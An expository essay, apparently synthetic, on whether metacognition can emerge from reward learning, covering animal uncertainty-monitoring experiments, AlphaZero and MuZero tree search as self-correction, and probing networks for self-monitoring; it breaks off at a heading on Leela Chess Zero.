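# Emergent metacognition in reinforcement learning and self-play

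## What metacognition is, and what it means to have it without explicit representation

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the results to control them. A student monitors her reading when she notices that she hasn't taken in a page, and controls it when she goes back to the top. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the 1970s, and it now covers cases ranging from feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue to deciding to check one's arithmetic. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that researchers still disagree about where ordinary cognition ends and metacognition begins.

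In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. In self-play, a variant of this, the agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Developers often reward only the outcome, such as a won game or a correct answer, and not how the agent manages its own thinking. The agent might still learn to manage its thinking, because noticing and acting on an unreliable first answer should earn it more reward. Conway-Smith (2026) holds instead that engineers have to build metacognition into a machine deliberately, in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how people acquire metacognitive skills. Animals are a useful first case because nobody can program rules into them.

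### Object level and meta level

Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed the field's standard framework in 1990. They divided cognition into an object level, which carries out a task such as recalling a word or judging a distance, and a meta level, which holds some model of how the task is going. Monitoring passes information up from the object level to the meta level, while control passes instructions down, such as to carry on, stop or try another method. For a student learning French vocabulary from cards, retrieving the meaning of a word belongs to the object level. Her judgement that she will have forgotten it by Friday belongs to the meta level, and she exercises control when that judgement makes her put the card back in the pile.

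Monitoring would do an animal little good if it never affected control. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) argues that monitoring probably evolved for control. It lets primates look for information when they lack it and stop an effortful search once they have found enough.

In this scheme, object and meta are roles, and one mechanism might fill both. Some philosophers and psychologists require more than these roles. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, separates a loose concept, which covers any process under executive control, from a strict one that requires metarepresentation, a mental state about another mental state. Conway-Smith is strict in a different way. His thesis reserves "metacognitive control" for regulation that aims at a mental process as an end in itself, and treats regulation that serves an outside goal as ordinary cognitive control.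 An agent that reconsiders a move only to win the game would then not be exercising metacognitive control, however well it did so. The wider definition, monitoring plus control, at least leaves some questions that experiments can answer.

### Four meanings of "explicit"

People who ask whether an agent has metacognition "explicitly" may mean any of four things. They may be asking whether its designers wrote the metacognitive strategy in, whether a separate component holds it, whether an observer can decode it from the activations (the momentary activity levels of a network's units or an animal's neurons), or whether the agent can report it in words.

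Typing shows how monitoring can be explicit in one sense but not in others. Skilled typists slow down by a fraction of a second on the keystroke after an error. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, use this as their example of automatic monitoring, and they note that experiments can separate it from the typist's ability to report her mistake. If no one taught her to slow down, then nobody wrote the strategy in, and she may also be unable to put it into words. But a researcher might well be able to tell from a recording of her brain activity that an error had just occurred, so the monitoring could be explicit in the sense of decodable. Her typing speed alone doesn't show whether errors are detected by a separate mechanism or by the same circuits that move her fingers.

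A colleague of hers might have learned from a manual to reread every word he typed in a hurry. At first he could recite the rule, but after ten years he may follow it without noticing and struggle to say what he does. Conway-Smith's theory describes how practice turns explicit strategies into automatic routines like this one. A strategy can therefore lose one kind of explicitness and keep another, so the phrase "metacognition without explicit representation" is incomplete unless we specify which kind is missing.

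### Learning to decline from payoffs alone

To see how far an agent can get without any of this machinery, suppose an animal hears a tone and must press one lever if it is high and another if it is low. It can also press a third lever to decline the trial. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.2 for declining.

These payoffs are the rewards. The animal's policy is the mapping from its situation (here, the tone as it hears it) to the probabilities of the three presses. The value of a press is the total future reward the animal can expect after making it. In this example each trial ends with its own payoff and has no effect on the next one, so the value of a press is simply its average payoff. If the animal's chance of being right about a tone is *p*, answering is worth

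*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

Declining is always worth 0.2, so answering is worse whenever 2*p* − 1 is below 0.2, which happens when *p* is below 0.6.

| Chance of being right | Value of answering | Value of declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | decline |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | no difference |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | answer |

The animal does not have to know any of this algebra. It can keep a running average *V* for each press on each tone, and after a payoff *r* move that average a small step towards it:

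*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

If the step size α is 0.1 and the average starts at zero, a correct answer moves it to 0.1, and an error on the next occasion moves it to 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.01. Over hundreds of trials, the average settles around 2*p* − 1. If the animal usually presses the lever with the highest average, and occasionally tries the others to keep their averages current, it will end up declining the tones near the boundary and answering the rest.

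Declining the hard tones improves the animal's results. Suppose half the tones are hard (*p* = 0.5) and half are easy (*p* = 0.9). An animal that always answers earns an average reward of 0.4 per trial and is right 70% of the time. If it declines the hard tones, it earns 0.5 per trial and is right on 90% of the trials it takes. It has stored only the reward each lever has given on each tone, with no estimate of its own confidence and no model of its own hearing, yet to an onlooker it seems to know when it does not know.

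An observer who found *V* inside the animal could still calculate the animal's chance of being right as (*V* + 1)/2. Confidence can therefore be decoded from a learner that does not use confidence as such.

Two changes to the set-up distinguish an animal that stores only the average payoff for each tone from one that estimates *p*, its chance of being right. The first is to distract the animal, so that its chance on a particular tone falls from 0.9 to 0.5. An animal with only stored averages will still answer, because the distraction doesn't change the average for that tone. The second is to raise the penalty for an error from 1 to 3. Answering is then worth 4*p* − 3, and the threshold below which the animal should decline rises to 0.8. An animal with only old averages will keep answering where *p* is 0.7, losing an average of 0.2 per trial, until it has received enough new payoffs. One that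 estimates *p* could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of the new penalty.

Distraction would have a quite different effect if the running averages were attached to something inside the animal, such as how clearly its hearing favoured one side of the boundary on this trial. The update rule stays the same, but the animal now comes to decline whenever the internal signal is weak, whatever the tone and whatever the cause of the weakness. It has learned to monitor its own state, and it has learned this from reward. So learning from reward and metacognition are not rival explanations of the same behaviour. What matters is which signal the learned values attach to. (Declining is also only the simplest form of control; an agent that can think for longer faces the harder problem of whether more thinking is worth its cost.)

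### The dispute over monkeys

Comparative psychologists, who study cognition across species, have argued for two decades over an experiment much like this one. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a version with a macaque called Murph. On each trial Murph saw a box of lit pixels at one of sixty densities. The correct response was "sparse" for the thirty lowest densities and "dense" for the thirty highest. Correct responses earned food, and errors led to a timeout. A third response brought on the next trial, with no food or feedback. Skipping a hard trial could still have value, which includes future reward, because it avoided a timeout and brought the next chance of food sooner. Over about 3,000 trials, Murph skipped mostly around densities 30 and 31, where he was most likely to be wrong. People often show nearly the same pattern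 in this task, and say they skip because they feel unsure.

Memory tests go a step further because the difficulty is not visible on the screen. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed monkeys an image, made them wait, and then tested whether they could pick it out. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys' accuracy fell as the wait grew longer, and that after long waits they declined more often but stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take. The same paper describes a betting version by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which monkeys saw six pictures, picked the familiar one out of nine, and then chose between two icons. One icon paid a large reward only if the answer had been right, while the other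 always paid a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

Sceptics reply with the example of the averaging learner. Subias and colleagues list four criteria, due to Hampton, that the field generally accepts for demonstrating metacognition. There must be a primary behaviour that experimenters can score, its accuracy must vary, the animal must show a secondary behaviour that regulates the primary one, and performance must benefit. The tone learner meets all four. Carruthers and Williams make the related objection that an animal may be acting on an estimate of risk, a fact about its prospects in the world, without being aware that it is uncertain.

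Experimenters tried to break the link between particular stimuli and particular payoffs. In Smith, Redford and colleagues' *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, humans and monkeys got feedback only after each block of trials, so they could not easily connect a reward with the response that earned it. The humans and one of the two monkeys still used the uncertainty response adaptively. Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith ran a stricter test in 2010, in which monkeys met the most difficult trials only under deferred feedback. The monkeys still declined those trials selectively. Couchman and colleagues concluded that associative learning, in which an animal links stimuli and responses to their consequences, could not explain this behavior.

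In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) used simulations to show that a simple associative model of reinforcement learning reproduced the key findings of Couchman and colleagues, along with several others that had been cited against associative accounts. The tone example shows why deferred feedback need not prevent this kind of learning. Suppose the animal gets only the total reward for a block of four trials and credits that total to every press it can still remember making. On average, the other three trials add the same amount whichever press it made on a given trial, so all the stored values shift up or down together and keep their order. The animal still learns to decline the hard tones, but more slowly because the averages are noisier.

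Smith, Zakrzewski and Church then challenged the use of such models as evidence. They fitted two models to Murph's responses, each with two adjustable numbers. In the associative model, the tendency to answer weakens towards the middle of the density scale, and the animal skips when that tendency falls below a fixed threshold. In the metacognitive model, the animal sets two confidence criteria on the scale and skips anything between them. Across 180 response proportions, the average error was 0.019 for the associative model and 0.014 for the metacognitive model. When they fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's output instead of the monkey's behaviour, the average error fell to 0.0013. The two models make nearly identical predictions, so a good fit by either one is no evidence about the mental process behind Murph's responses.

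That seems right, and if so, the fit of the associative model doesn't show that the monkey is not metacognitive. Le Pelley's result still supports the more modest claim that a learner guided only by reward can end up behaving as the monkeys did, whatever the monkeys were in fact doing. That claim is the important one for the question of whether reward is enough.

The better replies to the sceptics come from experiments that change the cues available to the animal. An average stored for one set of stimuli doesn't help with a new set, so it is informative to test whether the animal's skill transfers. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) gave monkeys a series of generalisation tests. Studies of this type have found that monkeys decline memory tests more often after longer waits and on trials where they never saw an image to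 remember. In another study, Washburn and colleagues disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic stimulation of the brain. The monkey still used the escape response appropriately, although nothing on the screen marked the disrupted trials. This is close to the distraction case above, and a learner whose averages belong to visible stimuli would fail it, but the result comes from a single monkey. Transfer is also limited. Hampton wrote in a 2019 review that monkeys generalise a metacognitive skill to other domains "at least weakly".

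Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from experiments that act directly on the brain. Subias and colleagues describe several in which researchers temporarily disabled parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys did as well as before on the memory or perception task, but their confidence judgements got worse. In one of these studies, by Cai and colleagues, the monkeys based their confidence judgements on their own reaction times only while the disruption lasted, as though they had lost an internal cue and fallen back on an external one. In a purely behavioural study, Ferrigno and colleagues found that high-contrast pictures raised monkeys' confidence without making them more accurate. If a single quantity drove both the answer and the confidence judgement, it would be hard to change one without changing the other.

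### What the reviews conclude

In *A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies*, Smith, Couchman and Beran (2014) claimed a strong consensus for looking beyond associative accounts, though they had taken a side in the debate themselves. Ten years later, Subias and colleagues reached a similar conclusion: great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and low-level associative learning cannot fully explain their behavior. They add that whether these abilities should be called metacognition is still debated. Basile and Hampton (2014) had taken a middle position that fits the evidence well. They treat metacognition as a discrimination problem and try to identify which signal controls the response. The signal may be public, such as a blurry picture or the animal's own visible hesitation, in which case an onlooker could use it equally well. It may also be private,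 and the usual example is the strength of a memory.

Most of the laboratory monkeys went through long training with food and timeouts, so these results don't show that monkeys acquire the ability without reward. There is some evidence from untrained monkeys. Rosati and Santos gave wild macaques a single trial each with food hidden in one of two tubes, and the monkeys tended to look first when they had not seen where it went. But Subias and colleagues consider that experiment too weakly controlled to be sufficient evidence on its own. Reward training may also not be enough to produce the ability. Capuchin monkeys learn from reward too, but under similar training they are reluctant to use an uncertainty response that macaques adopt readily. Capuchins may lack the capacity, or they may be more willing to take risks, since they skipped hard trials more often after experimenters changed the payoffs.

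Heyes and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit metacognition. Implicit metacognition runs automatically and needs little attention. Simple mechanisms, including model-free reinforcement learning (learning from running averages, without a model of what actions lead to), may be enough for everything that animals achieve. They think even a separate evaluation of one's own decisions, which the frontal-cortex experiments suggest, could be automatic and learned in this way. Explicit metacognition in their sense is conscious, held in working memory, and usually reportable in words. They argue that people learn it from others, such as parents, teachers and coaches, who name feelings of certainty and doubt and show how to interpret them.

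There is good evidence that teaching affects metacognition. Metacognitive training improves schoolchildren's reading and mathematics, and adults in the laboratory can learn to reverse how they interpret a feeling. Most people take ease of processing as a sign that something is familiar, but after practice with material in which the new items are easier to process, they start to take ease as a sign of novelty. Heyes and colleagues concede that there is less support for their stronger claim, that cultural selection has shaped these skills over generations. The distinction between their two kinds of metacognition is also less clear than their proposal requires. They name sensitivity to mental load as a hallmark of explicit metacognition, yet Hampton's review reports that a competing load impairs monkeys' uncertainty judgements, and does so more than it impairs the judgements the monkeys are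 uncertain about. Monkeys have no one to teach them metacognition, so either sensitivity to load is a poor hallmark or something they class as explicit can develop without culture.

If the division holds even roughly, we could expect an agent that learns by playing against itself to acquire only implicit metacognition. The case is less clear for a language model first trained on human writing, because that writing contains a lot of explicit metacognition.

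### Three tests for a trained network

Matching behaviour is weak evidence that a network has learned to monitor itself. The claim needs the sort of evidence that moved the debate about monkeys, which would show whether the agent's strategy depends on its own state or only on the stimulus. This is harder to show in a network than in an animal. Many networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same internal state, and repeating a trial can't separate the two. One way around this is to train two copies from different random starting points, so that they make somewhat different mistakes. If each copy hesitates more over its own mistakes than over the other copy's, it is responding to something about itself. If both hesitate over the same inputs, they have probably learned which inputs are hard in general, as the tone learner did.

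The next thing to check is whether the strategy transfers to inputs or tasks for which the network has never received a reward. It seems wise not to require strong transfer, since transfer is weak in monkeys and human metacognition may itself be partly domain-specific. Even partial transfer is evidence against a memorised list of difficult cases, but it doesn't rule out a learned response to some public cue that the old and new tasks share.

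The remaining test is whether an internal variable causes the behaviour, and it requires two tools. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might record the activations on ten thousand problems, label each problem by whether the network went on to get it right, train the probe on half of them and test it on the other half. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Anyone can compute the tone learner's chance of being right from its stored payoffs, for instance, but no step in its own operation does so. A powerful enough probe may even compute the quantity itself from information about the input in the activations, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with probes that get only the input.

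An intervention provides stronger evidence than a probe alone. The researcher changes the activations, for instance by pushing them in the direction that the probe associates with "about to be wrong". If the network then declines more often or thinks for longer, while its underlying answers stay as good as they were, the variable functions as a monitor. The frontal-cortex experiments use the same logic. An intervention that also ruins the answers is much harder to interpret, because the researcher may simply have damaged the network.

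A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain amount of data, did not find a particular quantity in a particular place. The quantity may be encoded in a form that a simple classifier can't read, spread over several layers, or present only at a moment that nobody recorded. The researcher may also have had too few examples or looked for the wrong quantity. For example, a network might track how much its candidate answers disagree, but nothing that corresponds to "probability of being correct". Repeated failures with different probes in different layers make absence more likely but do not establish it, and a network can pass the behavioural tests even though every probe so far has failed.

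## How AlphaZero corrects its own judgement, and which parts of that were written in

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that the program began with random moves and reached a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours. It lost no games to Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs, in a 100-game chess match.

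AlphaZero looks ahead to check the move its neural network proposes, and may choose a different one. It then trains the network to propose the chosen move next time. This looks much like monitoring and control. Whether it counts as emergent depends on which steps the designers wrote in and which the system learned.

### The training loop

The network takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs. The first is its policy, a probability for each possible move. The second is a number *v* that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. This estimate is the position's value, because the only reward in these games comes at the end. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

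Before every move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The search works in passes called simulations, and during training it runs 800 per move. Each simulation follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree and uses the evaluation to update a running average for each move along the path. The animal in the tone example kept similar averages for its levers, but it averaged payoffs it received from the world, while AlphaZero mostly averages its network's own predictions.

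A formula decides which move a simulation follows at each position. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, write it out and describe it as handcrafted. The search follows the move *a* with the highest score, where

score = *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* *P*(*s*,*a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value of the simulations that included the move, and *P*(*s*,*a*) is the network's probability for it, known as the prior. *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the move, *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. The first term is high for moves that have led to good results so far. The second is high for moves that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

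When the simulations are over, AlphaZero chooses its move from the visit counts. In training it picks each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the visits, π(*a*), and in matches it plays the most visited move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result *z*. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + a small penalty on large weights,

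where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to move *a*. The first term pulls the network's value towards the actual result. The second pulls its probabilities towards the visit shares, so the network learns to predict where the search will spend its effort. The updated network guides the next games. In chess, DeepMind ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games.

### A worked example

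Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a capture with a network prior of 0.8 and a retreat with a prior of 0.2, and that *c* is 1.5. As long as both moves have the same average value, the formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so after 100 simulations the capture would have about 80 visits and the retreat about 20.

Now suppose that the averages at this point are 0.1 for the capture and 0.5 for the retreat, because the search has found a strong reply to the capture. √*N*(*s*) is 10, so the scores are

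capture: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.25

retreat: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.64.

The search switches to the retreat. If the averages stay the same, it keeps choosing the retreat for more than 600 simulations, until the capture's second term has grown enough for the search to try the capture occasionally.

| Simulations so far | Visits to the capture | Visits to the retreat | Retreat's share |
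|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 80 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 800 | about 80 | about 720 | 0.90 |

The network gave the capture a probability of 0.8, but the search ended with shares of about 0.10 for the capture and 0.90 for the other move. Those shares become the new training target. The network's original probabilities give a policy loss of about 1.47 against this target (using natural logarithms). The loss would fall to its minimum of about 0.33 if the network learned to output those shares.

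Grill and colleagues prove that the visit shares approximate the probabilities that give the highest expected value, minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty weakens as simulations accumulate. In the example, the exact probabilities after 800 simulations are also about 0.10 and 0.90. After 200 simulations they are already about 0.20 and 0.80, but the visit shares have only reached 0.40 and 0.60. The visit shares change more slowly because earlier visits still count towards them. Grill and colleagues built a variant of AlphaZero that uses the exact probabilities, and it reliably outperformed the original, most clearly when there were few simulations.

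### Why the search improves on the policy that guides it

The network can improve by learning from a search that relies on its own evaluations, because the search applies it to positions that are easier to judge than the original one. If the capture loses a bishop three moves later, the network may miss this from the current position, but it can evaluate the position in which the bishop is gone. The rules guarantee that the positions in the tree are reachable, and where a line of play finishes the game, the search uses the true result instead of an estimate. Silver and colleagues add that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors.

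The network then learns from the correction. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same scheme independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration. A tree search is the slow expert, and a network is the fast apprentice that imitates it. The apprentice generalises from the positions the expert has analysed to new ones, and guides the expert's next searches. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes this as a form of policy iteration, in which an agent alternates between improving a policy and learning the improved version. In expert iteration, each improvement comes from searching several moves ahead instead of one.

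Anthony and colleagues tested the two halves of the cycle separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without looking ahead, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations led it to win only 56% of games against the original version. When they ran the whole cycle, networks from late in training comfortably beat full searches from earlier in training.

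Another experiment compared two training targets. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, while another learned the share of the search's visits each move received, as AlphaZero does. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 57% against the other. When the search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves, a network trained on the shares is penalised little for preferring either one, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters. The visit shares therefore pass some of the search's uncertainty on to the network.

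One weakness of the check is that the network's proposal also determines how closely the search examines each alternative. Suppose that the network gives an excellent move a prior of 0.001, that untried moves start with an average value of zero, and that another move already has an average of 0.5. Even after 800 simulations, the excellent move's score is only about 0.04, so the search never tries it. AlphaZero's designers countered this by mixing random noise into the priors at the current position during training, which, as Anthony and colleagues explain, allows the search to try any move.

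The other weakness is that the same network proposes moves and supplies the evaluations used to check them. If it misjudges a whole type of position, the error appears throughout the search tree and averaging can't remove it. More search may then make AlphaZero more confident in the mistake. Only the final results of games can correct such an error, and only if self-play reaches those positions often enough.

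### What MuZero removed

Silver and colleagues list the game knowledge they gave AlphaZero. It received the rules, which the search uses to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The rules also shaped the format of the network's inputs and outputs, and the network's architecture matched the grid of the board. The typical number of legal moves set the amount of noise, and chess and shogi games that went on too long counted as draws. The search procedure, the selection formula and the number of simulations matter most for the question of metacognition, but the list omits them because none of them is knowledge about a particular game.

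DeepMind's next program, MuZero, replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with a substitute learned by a network (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Given a hidden state and an imagined move, it produces the next hidden state, and from each one it predicts the move probabilities, the value and any immediate reward. The network is trained only to make these predictions accurate, so the hidden state need not resemble a board, and the network need not represent the rules in a form that a person would recognise.

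| Part of the loop | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from an imagined move | designers | training |
| Which moves are legal, within the search | designers | training |
| Which moves are legal in the actual position | designers | designers |
| When an imagined game is over | designers | training |
| Tree search and selection formula | designers | designers |
| Simulations per move in training | designers (800) | designers (800 in board games, 50 in Atari) |
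| Move probabilities and values | training | training |

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. In Nelson and Narens's terms, MuZero learned through training almost everything that the designers had previously supplied at the object level, the level of the game itself. Almost nothing changed at the meta level, which controls what the program searches next and when it stops. The designers still wrote the selection formula, though they replaced the constant *c* with a term that grows very slowly as visits accumulate.

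Some of MuZero's results suggest that, at least in Atari, the written-in search matters more for training the network than for choosing moves during play. A fully trained MuZero performed well there with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing the network's first choice, and its results stopped improving at about 100 simulations. When Schrittwieser and colleagues also removed search from training, using a standard method without look-ahead on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. Whether a network can also learn to look ahead internally is a separate question. In Go, by contrast, MuZero kept improving when given up to a hundred times as much search time per move as in training.

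### Marcus's objection to the blank slate

DeepMind described AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and the press repeated the description. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* reported that AlphaGo Zero "began as a blank slate, knowing only the rules of Go". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that the blank-slate claim was badly overstated.

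Marcus treats an agent's cognition as a product of its innate algorithms, its innate formats for representing information, its innate knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing of the first three. AlphaZero has plenty of each, in its tree search, its board-shaped representations and its knowledge of the rules. Its network also uses convolution, which lets it recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus emphasises the tree search most, which DeepMind's programmers built in and reinforcement learning did not discover. He points out that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had no tree search, rules or game-specific representations, and so came closer to a blank slate. He suspects, but says he is only guessing, that DeepMind tried that program on Go and did not report the failure.

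Marcus also suggests that people probably learn to search a game tree by thinking "if I go there, and you go there". They might build this skill from their understanding of time, cause, other people's intentions, and advantages and disadvantages. If so, human players learn an ability that AlphaZero's designers built in.

AlphaZero learned its playing strategy through self-play. Stockfish relied on human work for its piece values, measures of king safety and pawn structure, opening book and endgame tables. AlphaZero had none of these, yet during training it came to use each of the twelve openings most popular with human players. It also searched only about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned judgement must account for much of its strength. The same algorithm worked for three games with nearly the same settings. *Learning to Play* (2026),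 a textbook, accepts this as a form of general *tabula rasa* learning, "albeit limited to three games". It adds that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, which suggests that the generality lies more in the procedure people designed than in what any one network learned.

MuZero weakens part of Marcus's case. He had objected that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game, and had predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either existing system. MuZero handled both without any rules in its search, so it had less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. But it kept the tree search, which was central to his argument. The claim that AlphaZero taught itself to play chess therefore holds up reasonably well against his criticism, but the claim that it taught itself to check its own moves does not, because no version of the program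 had to discover that looking ahead was useful.

### Is the loop reflection?

AlphaZero's search seems to qualify as reflection, if reflection means re-examining one's own provisional answer and revising it where needed. The prior is the provisional answer, the simulations test it, and the visit shares are the revised version. AlphaZero also retains the revision by training on it, whereas a chess player who changes her mind about one move may not learn from the change.

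The search also does some monitoring in the proper sense. The visit counts *N*(*s*,*a*) record how much of the program's own thinking has gone into each move, and the selection formula uses them to direct what it thinks about next. This is a simple meta level, with information coming up and instructions going down. Most of what the search tracks, however, concerns the game, such as how good the retreat is, and a sceptic could fairly call that ordinary cognition.

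AlphaZero's monitoring is clearly explicit in the first three of the four senses: its designers wrote it in, a separate component holds it, and an observer can read the counts straight from memory. It isn't explicit in the fourth sense, because AlphaZero can't report any of this in words. We are looking for an agent with a metacognitive strategy that nobody wrote in, so AlphaZero is nearly the opposite case.

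The designers also fixed how much AlphaZero searches. In training, it runs 800 simulations per move, whether the position has only one sensible move or is the most difficult of the game. A human player who spent equal time on every move would seem to have rather poor metacognition. AlphaZero does not estimate the value of computation, which is whether further search would help enough to justify the extra time.

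AlphaZero's network learns to predict visit shares, so its priors are in effect forecasts of where its own search will end up, and they steer that search. This learned selectivity is probably why AlphaZero needs so many fewer positions than Stockfish. Training thus produced something that regulates the program's thinking differently in every position. It still falls short of emergence, because AlphaZero learned only the content of this check, while the designers built in the checking itself by making visit shares a training target and fixing the priors' place in the search formula.

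### Learning when to stop and what to practise

A middle option is to keep the written-in search but let a learned estimate of the program's own state control it, for example by deciding when to stop. A designer could run many full searches, pause each one at intervals, and record whether the move leading at that point still led at the end. A small network could then learn to predict this from the counts and averages so far, and the program would stop searching once the leading move was unlikely to change.

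The example of the capture and the retreat shows why a learned stopping rule would need more than the size of the lead. After 100 simulations the capture leads by 80 visits to 20, and a rule based only on that lead would stop the search and play the wrong move. A rule that also used the average values would continue, because the retreat has the higher average despite having fewer visits. The retreat takes the lead just after 160 simulations and keeps it. A good rule for matches would stop there, since the remaining 640 or so simulations would not change the move. The same rule could be a poor one for training, where those simulations raise the retreat's share of the target from 0.50 to 0.90.

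In MuZero's Atari results, performance levelled off at about 100 simulations, so a program allowed many more could stop early and lose little performance. In Go, more search kept helping, so to save computation, a program would have to tell easy positions from hard ones and search the easy ones less.

*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses learned self-assessment to choose where training games start. Ordinary AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position, so it spends much of its time on positions it has already mastered. The modified version instead starts half of its training games from positions it has recently misjudged. "Search control" here means the choice of starting positions, not how long or where the program searches at a given move.

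Regret measures how badly the search misjudged the game from a given position onward. It is the average squared difference between the search's value for each move played from that position on and the final result. Suppose AlphaZero loses a game (*z* = −1) after valuing its last four moves at 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.9. The regret at the first of these positions is about 1.2. At the third it is about 0.13, because the search's values from there on are much closer to −1.

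This calculation requires a finished game, but the search also visits many positions that never occur on the board. Tsai and colleagues therefore add an output to the network that learns to rank positions by regret. They found that ranking worked better than predicting regret directly, because most positions have almost no regret and the regret of the others changes as the program improves. The program stores the highest-regret positions, replays them, and updates their regret after each replay. As its judgement of a position improves, it returns to that position less often. Choosing positions this way is similar to what the student in the previous section does when she puts a French word back in the pile because she expects to forget it.

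The gains were moderate but fairly consistent. On small boards for Go, Othello and Hex, the new version averaged 77 Elo points above ordinary AlphaZero, enough to score about 61% against it. It finished 89 points above Go-Exploit, an earlier method that restarts from past positions chosen at random. This comparison matters more here because it suggests that the benefit comes from choosing positions by regret, not just from varying the start.

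Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9×9 Go program that already won 69.3% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Training with regret-guided starts raised its win rate to 78.2%, while the two older methods left it at about 70%. The extra outputs slowed training by about 25% for a small network and 3% for a larger one. They ran each experiment only twice and did not test full-size Go.

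They also report that the average regret of stored positions fell between entering and leaving the store (in Go, from 0.655 to 0.296), and take this as a sign that the program was correcting its mistakes. Some of the fall would probably happen without any learning, because a position can enter the store after one game that happened to go badly, and a second game from it will then tend to look better. The results against other programs are better evidence.

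The regret ranking is a more convincing monitor than the visit counts because it learns from the program's own past errors. But the designers again decided that the program should monitor itself, defined the quantity to monitor and wrote the rule that acts on it. It is also unclear whether the ranking tracks this program's own weaknesses or positions that are hard for any program of similar strength. Swapping the lists of two separately trained copies, as in the test described earlier, would help to settle this.

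## What self-play networks learned beyond the written search

AlphaZero's designers wrote its tree search, but the network that guides the search learned its computation through self-play. The network is trained to predict the search's results, so it might learn to do some of the looking ahead itself. Researchers have tested this by switching off the search and studying a single forward pass, in which the network turns a board position into move probabilities.

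Most of this work concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of AlphaZero's type. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a recent version of its network, BT4, played without search and won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Strong play alone doesn't show that the network looks ahead, though. A knight attacking two pieces at once forms the same pattern wherever it stands, and a network could learn to favour thousands of such patterns without working out what happens next.

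### How Jenner and colleagues looked inside Leela

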